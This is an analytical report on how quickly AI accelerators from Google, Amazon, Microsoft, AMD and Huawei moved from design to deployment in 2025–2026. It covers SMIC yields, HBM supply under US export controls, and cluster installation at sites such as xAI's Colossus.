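Google has published less about its recent chips. It announced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in April 2025 and launched it in November, according to Techzine's *Google launches long awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing*. Google's November 6 announcement, *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025), used the term "general availability," but SiliconANGLE's *Google unleashes Ironwood TPUs, new Axion instances as AI inference demand surges* (2025) reported that customers would get the chips in the coming weeks. Google may have been using Ironwood for its own models long before that, but there is no good public date for the chip's tape-out, first silicon or first internal use.

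Orders for Ironwood were large from the start. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis told clients that TPU orders for 2026 were rising sharply because Google would begin selling whole systems to other companies. In October Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026 (Anthropic, *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, 2025). The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reported that Anthropic's first phase was 400,000 Ironwood chips, in finished racks worth about $10 billion.

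These figures describe plans and orders, not installed chips. The closest figure to a production count is Epoch AI's estimate of 441,000 TPUs for one quarter in early 2026, which may include older generations. Google plans to follow Ironwood with two chips. The Next Web expects Anthropic to be the main customer for these chips, with 3.5 gigawatts of capacity due to come online in 2027.

Amazon's dates are more regular. It announced Trainium2 in November 2023 and opened it to customers in December 2024, when it also unveiled Trainium3 (Amazon, *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available*, 2024). Trainium3 became available on December 2, 2025 (AWS, *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training*, 2025). Both chips took about 12 months from announcement to availability, but this interval is a poor measure of manufacturing time because Amazon's cloud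 business launches its chips at its main conference, which it holds at about the same time every year.

Amazon was also using Trainium3 before customers could rent it. Amazon says that Bedrock, its service for running AI models, was already handling production work on the chip on launch day.

Trainium2 is the best case for measuring a cloud company's ramp. In December 2024 Amazon was planning Project Rainier, a cluster with hundreds of thousands of the chips for Anthropic. A year later it had connected more than 500,000. If Amazon installed all of them after the launch, it averaged about 42,000 a month. A 64-chip Trainium2 system reaches 83.2 petaflops, or 1.3 per chip, compared with about 2 for an H100 at eight bits. The monthly average was equivalent to about 27,000 H100s. Nvidia was selling roughly 100,000 H100s a month by the eighth month.

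The total number of Trainium2 chips was higher. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said more than a million were "in production," according to *Amazon Unveils Trainium3 as AWS Touts Multi-Billion Trainium Business* on the news aggregator Particle.news. He could have meant chips that Amazon had made or chips that were running workloads.

### Microsoft's Maia chips

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*. Microsoft hoped to use its next accelerator, code-named Braga, in its data centers in 2025. In June 2025 The Information reported that Braga was at least six months late and that mass production would slip to 2026. According to Reuters, The Information attributed the delay to unexpected design changes, staff shortages and high turnover.

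According to other summaries of the same report, OpenAI, which uses Microsoft's data centers, asked for new features late in development, and the changes made the chip unstable in simulations. Some teams lost up to a fifth of their members, according to TechSpot. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell* adds that managers froze the design despite internal concerns. All of this comes from one article and its three unnamed sources, so the summaries don't confirm one another.

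In this case, close contact between designer and user apparently let an important user reopen the design, though this contact is supposed to be an advantage of making your own chips. A company that sells one chip to many customers can more easily refuse a request to change the design.

Microsoft reported that the work after first silicon went much better. Its *Maia 200* (2026), published on January 26, announced that the chip was already in a data center near Des Moines, Iowa. AI models were running on the chip within days of the first packaged part's arrival. Microsoft also said that going from first silicon to the first rack took less than half as long as in comparable programs, but it did not name those programs or say how many weeks it took.

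Maia 200 is a modern accelerator with over 140 billion transistors. It draws up to 750 watts and has about 200 times the first TPU's memory bandwidth, so simplicity can't explain its quick deployment as it can the first TPU's. Microsoft credits preparation. Its engineers simulated the whole system early and tested the network and liquid cooling before the final chips were ready. At launch, Microsoft was using the chip itself, but outside developers could get only a preview of its programming tools.

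*Microsoft Recalibrates Its AI Chip Roadmap*, a July 2025 article on the investor site GuruFocus, reported that Microsoft had finished designing Braga in June. Braga is probably the same chip as Maia 200, since both reportedly slipped from 2025 to 2026, though GuruFocus treats them as different chips.

If so, Microsoft went from finished design to announced deployment in 30 to 34 weeks. Fabrication and packaging normally take about 27 weeks, which leaves three to seven for making masks, bring-up and installing the first rack. Microsoft could have managed this by paying for priority lots, or the design may have been ready earlier than GuruFocus reported.

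Microsoft was using Maia 200 in production by October 12, 2026, when it unveiled Maia 300 (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*). It has not announced how many Maia 200 chips it has installed. It plans to deploy Maia chips at multi-gigawatt scale from 2027, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

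### AMD's MI300X and Helios

AMD sells accelerators to other companies, as Nvidia does. It announced the MI300X in June 2023 and launched it that December, and Microsoft made it available to cloud customers in May 2024. AMD's revenue from the MI300 family passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. If each chip cost $15,000, that would be about 67,000 chips in three months, far fewer than Nvidia's H100 sales at a similar stage.

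The MI300X came in ordinary eight-GPU servers, so it was fairly simple to install. But Microsoft skipped AMD's next two accelerators because of unreliable Samsung memory and poor software, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026).

AMD's first rack-scale system, Helios, holds 72 of its MI455X accelerators. AMD presented the design in June 2025. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted that AMD would make only samples and small numbers in the second half of that year, with mass production and the first useful output coming only in the second quarter of 2027. An AMD vice president, Anush Elangovan, replied that Helios was on target for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch Is Total BS* noted that the "shipments"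 AMD promised could mean anything from early test chips to full volume.

AMD said on its first-quarter earnings call that it had begun sampling its MI450 GPUs (Wccftech, *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs*, 2026). It formally launched its Helios system in July (AMD, 2026). Converge Digest (2026) listed Helios as in full production, with initial shipments at the end of September and a ramp in the fourth quarter.

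On November 3, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first racks online and were running their models on them (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). According to 박 (2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*), Reuters described Meta as testing early systems, which sounds like an earlier stage of deployment.

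AMD shipped in 2026, as it had said it would. SemiAnalysis's date for the first useful output now looks too late, unless the customers were only running tests, but its date for the large-scale ramp could still be correct. AMD forecast that its total revenue would rise by about $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter. If all of that came from Helios racks at $3 million each, and both assumptions are guesses, AMD would ship about 400 racks a month, compared with more than 1,000 a month for Rubin.

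The Helios rack appears to have caused more trouble than the chip. Shan and colleagues reported in July that Helios was ramping slowly, partly because of its internal cables. The switch trays alone contain 1,728 cables, and each is a possible point of failure during assembly. Nvidia dropped such cables for Rubin after similar trouble with Blackwell, but AMD could no longer change Helios by the time Nvidia announced this.

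The electrical signals between AMD's GPUs and the switches also weaken too much, so a rack needs more than 550 retimers, chips that restore a signal partway. Technicians have to tune the retimers when they start up the rack. AMD buys the retimers and the switches from Broadcom, so some faults take both companies to fix.

AMD's software was also behind schedule. The MI455X uses a completely different instruction set from its predecessor, whereas the instruction set of Nvidia's Rubin is close to Blackwell's. AMD aimed to have automated nightly tests for two popular inference programs by its July event, but missed that date and moved the target to October. Shan and colleagues blamed the delay on AMD's own engineers having too few stable GPU clusters.

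Large customers can now do some of this software work themselves. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software working on AMD hardware. If AI agents can regularly do this, adopting another company's chip will take much less time than before.

### The public dates compared

A blank cell means there is no good public date or figure.

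| Accelerator | Tape-out or first silicon | Announced | First deployment | First evidence of large numbers | Source and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | | May 2016 | 2015 | | Jouppi and colleagues, Jouppi: company engineers |
| Ironwood | | April 2025 | November 2025 (outside customers) | Early 2026: about 441,000 TPUs in a quarter | Techzine, Vahdat and Lohmeyer: company announcements; Epoch AI: model |
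| Ironwood's successors | | 2026 | | | The Next Web: press |
| Trainium2 | | November 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025: over 500,000 in one project | Amazon, Amazon: company announcements |
| Trainium3 | | December 2024 | By December 2, 2025 | | Amazon, AWS: company announcements |
| Maia 100 | | November 2023 | 2024 | | ITPro: press; GuruFocus: weak |
| Maia 200 | June 2025 (design finished) | January 26, 2026 | By January 26, 2026 | | GuruFocus: weak; Microsoft: company announcement |
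| MI300X | | June 2023 | By May 2024 | Second quarter of 2024: over $1 billion in revenue | AMD and Microsoft: company announcements |
| MI455X in Helios | Samples by the first-quarter 2026 earnings call | June 2025 | By November 3, 2026 | | Wccftech, Kovar: earnings calls |

The column for tape-out and first silicon is nearly empty, so the time from tape-out to deployment can be estimated only for Maia 200. The time from announcement to deployment is available for most rows, but it is a poor substitute because it varies mostly with when each company chose to announce its chip. It was about seven months for Ironwood and a year for each Trainium chip. It was negative for the first TPU because Google had used the chip for more than a year before announcing it.

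### How much time self-use saves

Maia 200 and Rubin make the best comparison because TSMC makes both on 3-nanometer processes and both designs were reportedly finished in June 2025. Microsoft had Maia 200 in a data center within about seven to eight months and, according to Nvidia's chief executive, had Rubin running in its cloud within about nine months. Microsoft therefore deployed its own chip one or two months faster, if it was faster at all, since either system may have started running some time before the announcement.

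The gap grows to about six months if you compare Maia's deployment with Rubin's first commercial sales. Nvidia spent the extra months preparing racks that many different buyers could install. A company making racks only for itself can avoid some of that work, but it still has to test them before it orders thousands.

AMD's dates suggest a similar limit on how much time a company could save by skipping outside sampling. AMD took roughly five months to go from sampling the MI455X to shipping it in volume, and Nvidia took about six months with Rubin. The saving would be smaller in practice because much of that time overlaps with production.

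The cloud companies' timelines also look shorter because they deploy fewer chips. Microsoft could truthfully announce a deployment after installing a single rack, while Nvidia's first quarter of Rubin sales came to $20 billion. Amazon has deployed hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips, but it took up to a year to connect the first half million for Project Rainier.

Google's results are hard to attribute to its using its own chips, because Google also has the most experience. It had built six generations of TPU before Ironwood, and it works with Broadcom, an established chipmaker. Meta also develops its chips with Broadcom, so a company without much experience can pay for a partner's.

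### First chips and reused designs

Inexperience does not always cause delays. Google deployed its first TPU quickly by keeping the design simple and installing the chip in servers it already had. Microsoft's second chip was much more complex and fell at least six months behind schedule before tape-out. AMD had made data center GPUs for years, but its first rack-scale system still had cable and signal problems.

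A first chip can also arrive on schedule but too late to be useful. Meta's first accelerator, the MTIA, was already old when Meta disclosed it. SemiAnalysis found that newer Nvidia chips had better performance per watt in most workloads, and Meta was then the largest buyer of H100s. Meta continued the program and reports that it has since deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips.

Meta now tries to save time by designing its newer chips to fit into existing racks. Meta (2026) says it can release a new chip every six months or less, compared with one to two years for the industry. Amazon reportedly also prepared its data centers to swap Trainium3 into racks built for Trainium2.

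The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips* describes Meta's six-month interval between chips as a development cycle, which could mislead readers. Even if each chip takes two years to develop, a company can release one every six months by having four teams start their designs six months apart.

### Cancelled and undisclosed chips

All of these timelines come from chips that their designers chose to announce. According to the encyclopedia article *Tensor Processing Unit*, Jonathan Ross, who worked on the first TPU, recalled that three groups at Google were developing AI accelerators and that Google selected only one. The 15-month figure is for the selected chip. Intel announced in January 2025 that it would not sell Falcon Shores, an accelerator it had promoted for years, so that chip has no launch date to include in an average.

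Leaving out failed designs makes new accelerators look faster and more certain than they are. Suppose companies start ten designs, deploy six of them 12 months after first silicon, and drop the other four. The published record would show an average of 12 months, but a planner who picked one of the ten at the start would have had only a 60 percent chance of getting a working chip in that time. Unfinished late chips have a similar effect. Microsoft reportedly pushed two planned designs, Braga-R and Clea, to 2028 or later, so neither can yet add a long delay to the record.

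Secrecy about successful chips biases the record in the other direction. Dating the first TPU from Google's announcement would place its deployment more than a year late. The chip OpenAI is developing with Broadcom may also be further along than outsiders can tell. According to Kovar, Su said in November 2026 that OpenAI had chosen AMD processors to run alongside its first custom accelerators, but she gave no dates for the accelerators.

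## Huawei Ascend production at SMIC

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, can't order accelerators from TSMC as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and AMD can, because US export controls forbid it. It increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make its Ascend accelerators, and SMIC has to work with older machines. Ascend is therefore the main case of a company building accelerators in volume without the best foreign tools and memory.

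Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Many contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the total partly reflects how fast Huawei could package parts it already had. The Ascend 950, which reached mass production in early 2026, is better evidence of what SMIC can produce, but so far there are only estimates of its output.

### What the export controls cut off

Since 2020, US rules have kept TSMC from making chips to Huawei's designs. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times with different masks. Each extra exposure takes machine time and creates another chance to ruin a die. Epoch AI puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin.

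The US government did not announce limits on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China until December 2, 2024, with full compliance due on December 31. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those two dates. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C accelerators. Some HBM also reached China after the deadline, soldered into non-functional chips that companies exported for their memory.

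### TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C

The 910C was Huawei's main accelerator in 2025. It joins two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the earlier 910B uses one. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C in which specialists found TSMC logic dies and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

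A teardown covers only a few chips, so it can't show what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts, but shipment estimates show that the share could have been very large. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 2025 chips needed about 1.46 million dies, and the 2024 chips needed between 0.5 and 0.8 million, depending on how many were 910Cs. The total of 2.0 to 2.2 million is well below the 2.9 million dies that came from TSMC.

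Huawei could in principle have built every Ascend it shipped in those two years from TSMC dies alone, even after losing a quarter of them in packaging. The shipment figures alone therefore don't prove any particular level of SMIC output, although Huawei did use SMIC dies too.

Direct estimates of SMIC's production are shaky. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for one million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of those dies would sit unused for lack of HBM. In the same analysis, they estimated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year if it had enough memory for all its logic dies. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since the second is lower even though it should also include TSMC's dies.

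| Part | 910C in 2025 | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC and SMIC | SMIC | SMIC |
| Memory | Samsung and SK Hynix | Probably Chinese, and probably not true HBM | Chinese HBM, perhaps with some smuggled HBM |

The 950 columns are Epoch AI's inferences, and nobody has published a comparable teardown of either chip. A cluster also contains network switches and data center processors, which Patel and colleagues believed TSMC was still making for Huawei through shell companies. If so, even a cluster whose accelerators came entirely from Chinese factories would have depended on TSMC.

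### Timelines of the 910B, 910C, 950PR and 950DT

Huawei did not announce when it sampled the 910B. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the Chinese internet company Baidu had ordered 1,600 that August and received about 1,000 by October. The chip made up most of Huawei's 2024 shipments.

Huawei had sent samples of the 910C to customers by November 2024 and planned to start mass production in the first quarter of 2025, according to Reuters. In March 2025 it launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which links up to 384 of the chips. In April its cloud division announced that the cloud version, CloudMatrix 384, was running at scale in the city of Wuhu, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展*. Reuters reported the same month that mass shipments of the 910C could begin in May.

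The 910C therefore took about six months to go from samples to mass shipments, roughly as long as Rubin. Huawei had an advantage, though, because it had dies in stock and could skip wafer processing for them.

Huawei announced the 950 series on September 18, 2025. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth. Both chips use the same logic die but different memory. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt. The 950DT is for training and decode, the stage in which a model generates its answer one piece at a time and needs much faster memory.

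Epoch AI reports that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as promised. Xu called its memory a low-cost form of HBM. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for ordinary HBM, and Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but can read it only half as fast.

| Chip | First samples or test use | Mass production | Shipments | First known deployment |
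|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | No good public date | No good public date | About 1,000 to Baidu by October 2023 | No good public date |
| 910C | By November 2024 | Planned for early 2025 | About 653,000 in 2025 (estimate) | By April 2025, in Wuhu |
| 950PR | No good public date | First quarter of 2026 | 750,000 planned for 2026 | No separate date from the 950DT |
| 950DT | By mid-2026 | Expected in the second half of 2026 | About 320,000 in 2026 (estimate) | September 2026, in Shanghai |

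### The 950DT in late 2026

By December 2026, customers were running the 950DT in commercial clusters, but there was no public count of how many chips Huawei had delivered.

Working 950DT chips existed months before the promised quarter. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) analyzes a recording of a 950DT system running a smaller version of V4, the model the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in April. The paper also reports that Huawei hardware had served part of DeepSeek's official service since the release, but does not specify which chips. The recorded system was a 16-way setup, so the recording is evidence of test systems, not of volume production.

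Huawei first displayed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine built from 950DT chips, at a Shanghai conference in July (Li, 2026, *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*). The displayed machine had 1,024 chips. Huawei had promised a version with up to 8,192 for the fourth quarter, but the clusters that press reports described by early December were much smaller.

In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom started a liquid-cooled cluster designed for up to 1,024 950DTs, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). A second cluster opened in November in the southern Chinese port city of Shantou to serve foreign users over undersea cables. It cost one billion yuan, or about $150 million. At $20,000 per chip, Epoch AI's guess at the price, the whole budget would buy 7,500 chips, so the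 real number must be lower.

Huawei also rents out the new chips through a cloud service, which opened in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) had reported both planned dates in September.

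The best evidence of live use comes from DeepSeek, which on December 1, 2026, published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend and said the system was already handling large-scale user traffic (叶, 2026, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*). TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) identified the hardware as Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Half of the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second.

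DeepSeek's published operating figures are stronger evidence than a launch announcement from Huawei because they come from a customer and describe actual use. They don't establish the scale, since DeepSeek gave its revenue per card, 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, but not the number of cards. The reports also don't distinguish the 950PR from the 950DT. Most of the input was text the system had already processed and stored, which makes fast answers easier.

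Running a finished model is also easier than training one. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia. So the date of Ascend's first live use doesn't show when a company could rely on it for training.

DeepSeek's orders may soon give a better idea of volume. ServerNews cites a September Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to deploy at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

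### How many Ascends are installed

Huawei's counts of installed machines suggest fewer chips and slower growth than the shipment estimates do. Xu reported in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 SuperPoDs since March, for over 20 customers. At 384 chips each, 300 machines would hold about 115,000 910Cs. A year later the total had passed 1,000 machines, or up to about 384,000 chips.

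Huawei thus installed about 50 SuperPoDs a month in the first half-year and about 58 a month in the following year. That is at most about 22,000 chips a month, whereas Nvidia was shipping 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month in December 2026. Customers also put 910Cs in ordinary servers, which presumably explains much of the gap between the number installed in SuperPoDs and the 653,000 that Huawei is estimated to have shipped in 2025. Some chips may also have shipped before a data center was ready for them.

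Sources disagree about which machines the figure of 1,000 covers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) attributes the total to the 910C, while 华尔街见闻's summary attributes it to the 950, which would imply about a million 950s, since each new machine holds 1,024. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei's chairman gave 1,000 as the total for all Ascend SuperPoDs and added only that large-scale commercial use of the 950 machines had begun.

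Huawei's cloud division runs some of the installed Ascend hardware, in Wuhu, Gui'an and Inner Mongolia. TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* reports that over 100,000 Ascend units serve the division's paying customers. It is unclear whether a unit means a die, a package or a card.

### SMIC's reported yields

Public figures for SMIC's yield come from unnamed sources and are now old:

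| Date of report | Yield | Source | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 20% | Reuters, unnamed source | 910Cs from SMIC |
| November 2024 | About 50% | Reuters, unnamed sources | 910Bs from SMIC |
| February 2025 | Close to 40% | Financial Times, unnamed sources | Huawei's latest AI chips |

Other estimates put the 910C's yield at around 30 percent. None of these figures is clearly defined, so the yield could be the share of dies that pass their first test or the share of finished packages that work.

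Reuters' 20 percent yield figure for the 910C may describe the finished package rather than a single die. The 910B and 910C use essentially the same die, so wafer processing alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two Reuters figures. If half of all dies work and a factory pairs them without testing, both dies will work in only a quarter of packages, and some packaging failures would bring that down to about 20 percent. This explanation is only a possibility, because chipmakers normally test dies first to avoid such waste.

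### Why the 950 has smaller dies

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on a wafer at random. If there are D defects per square centimeter and a die has an area of A square centimeters, the average die has DA defects. The share with none at all is:

Y = exp(−DA)

Suppose the 40 percent figure refers to the 910C's dies, which measure 6.65 square centimeters. Then D = −ln(0.40)/6.65, or about 0.14 defects per square centimeter. The dies in the 950 measure only about 4 square centimeters. With the same density of defects, exp(−0.14 × 4) gives a yield of about 58 percent. The other reported yields lead to a similar gain:

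| Yield on a 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield on a 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 48% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 58% |

A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, about 143 compared with about 80 of the larger ones, excluding incomplete dies at the edge. Yields of 58 percent for the smaller dies and 40 percent for the larger ones leave about 82 and 32 good dies per wafer. Each accelerator uses two dies, so one wafer supplies 41 of the newer 950 or 16 of the older 910C.

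Part of that gain comes from using less silicon in each accelerator. The total area of working dies rises by only about half. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change because of yield, since the company could no longer count on TSMC's dies and large dies are especially costly on an immature process.

The 58 percent is an illustration, not a forecast for the 950. SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, N+3, which may have more defects than the 910C's. If the defect density were 66 percent higher, the yield on a 400-square-millimeter die would fall back to 40 percent. But real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts, and a designer can sell some faulty dies with the damaged part switched off.

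### Wafer capacity and memory

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and more advanced nodes by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They argued that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck for Ascend, and that less than 10% of its capacity would be enough to make more than a million dies.

The yield arithmetic supports this. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. At 82 good dies per wafer, that takes about 26,000 wafers, or 2,200 a month, less than 4 percent of the estimated capacity. Even at the lowest yield in the table, Huawei would need only about 3,300 wafers a month. SMIC also uses these lines for phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but its capacity would have to be much smaller than Patel and colleagues estimated for wafers to limit Ascend production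 at this volume.

Their claim that at most 20,000 wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend dies goes too far. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million even if every die worked. At a 40 percent yield, they would produce about 640,000, which is still far more than Huawei has the memory to use.

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so the 653,000 that Huawei shipped in 2025 used about 5.2 million stacks. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs if it had unlimited memory. They noted that in trade talks China asked the United States to loosen limits on HBM but not on TSMC's services or lithography machines, which suggests that Chinese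 officials also saw HBM as the bottleneck.

### Two forecasts for 2026

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 looks very different, at 1.5 million Ascends. But the two forecasts agree closely about 2025, at 805,000 and 800,000 units, and about how many chips Chinese HBM can support. They differ over the other memory:

| Source of memory | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
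| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 240,000 950DTs |
| Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | None, if smuggling stopped | 430,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs |
| Other memory | None | 750,000 950PRs |
| Total | About 300,000 | 1.5 million |

The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's total. Huawei announced it ten days after Patel and colleagues published their forecast, in which they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them on a large scale. Huawei used slower memory in the 950PR but assigned the chip only the work that depends least on memory speed. DeepSeek's December figures would help show whether this succeeded, but they don't separate the 950PR from the 950DT.

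The forecasts also disagree about the HBM stockpile. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI assumes that what was left, together with HBM smuggled during 2025, was enough for 430,000 more 910Cs. Outsiders can't easily check either assumption because the 13 million stacks are China's total, which Huawei had to share with other companies.

Huawei is far behind Nvidia in total output under both forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips that of 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the gap in 2026 would be nearly 200-fold. These ratios compare theoretical speeds. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider, but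 the gap is narrower on tasks that depend on memory speed.

### Huawei's targets and results

Figures for Huawei's AI chip production and shipments in 2025 vary widely. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs that year. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei accelerator cards shipped in China over the year, according to 华尔街见闻.

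Some of these numbers may measure different things. An estimate of what SMIC could make would leave out the TSMC dies, which would explain why Kessler's figure was so low. But that can't explain all the disagreement. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarizes a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies around 300,000 in 2025, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimated. IDC's total fits the higher estimate better, though it doesn't separate the 910C from the 910B.

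The only figures for 2026 are plans and model estimates. Epoch AI's estimated total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. However, Epoch AI took its count of 950PRs, which make up half of the estimate, directly from a report of Huawei's plans, so that half is not an independent check on Huawei's target.

Huawei has been better at meeting its launch dates than at meeting demand. The 950PR arrived in the promised quarter, and 950DT clusters opened slightly early. In September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the 960DT, from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first, though the earlier date does not increase the supply of memory for the chip. At the same event, the company admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

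### Which shortage costs the most time

SMIC's older tools probably add weeks to the processing time of each wafer, though there is no good public figure for its cycle time. If repeated exposures added 20 mask layers, which is a guess, the usual 1 to 1.5 days per layer would mean three to four extra weeks. This would be a small part of the roughly half a year an accelerator normally spends in production.

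Low yield mainly wastes wafers, and it delays orders only when wafers are scarce. An order of 100,000 910Cs requires 200,000 good dies. If SMIC starts 500 wafers a week for it, filling the order takes about 12 weeks of output at a 40 percent yield and 25 weeks at 20 percent. At the lower yield, SMIC could still finish in about 12 weeks by starting 1,000 wafers a week, about a tenth of its estimated capacity at the end of 2025. It had less spare capacity earlier, and Reuters reported in 2024 that the 910B's poor yield had forced Huawei to cut its production targets and delay orders.

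Huawei shipped as many chips as it did in 2025 because it had bought dies and memory in advance. A company with the same factories but no stockpile could not have matched those shipments. Huawei then shortened the wait for domestic HBM by designing the 950PR to work without it. The chip entered mass production on time, but with half the memory speed of its predecessor.

Chips that do need HBM are delayed by years. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will start 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that a finished accelerator takes five months from the start of its memory wafer, so accelerators finished in 2026 contain memory that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT increases production steadily, that is about 110,000 wafers, compared with 210,000 started during 2026. The five-month lag therefore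 cuts the first year's supply by almost half. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach the equivalent of about one million H100s a year in 2028, four years after the memory controls. That would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

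## Installing delivered chips at xAI's Colossus and other sites

Installation at the data center is the last stage before accelerators can do useful work. The best-documented example of a fast installation is Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, and according to Musk, all 100,000 chips were online about six weeks later.

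Preparing the building usually takes longer than installing the chips. xAI started with an empty factory and needed a little over four months in total. OpenAI's partners built a site in Abilene, Texas, from the ground up and needed 15 to 18 months to get the first 50,000 chips running.

### From delivery to a full-scale job

Much of the work happens before delivery, when contractors install power lines, transformers, water pipes and chillers, and run network cable above where the racks will stand. When the racks arrive, technicians connect them to power, coolant and the network, start each server, and check that every GPU and memory module responds.

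Engineers then run the machines hard for hours or days, a step called burn-in, so that weak parts fail before a real job depends on them. They also test the network, first among a few racks and then across larger groups. GPUs that train a model together exchange results after every step, so one slow connection can hold up all of them.

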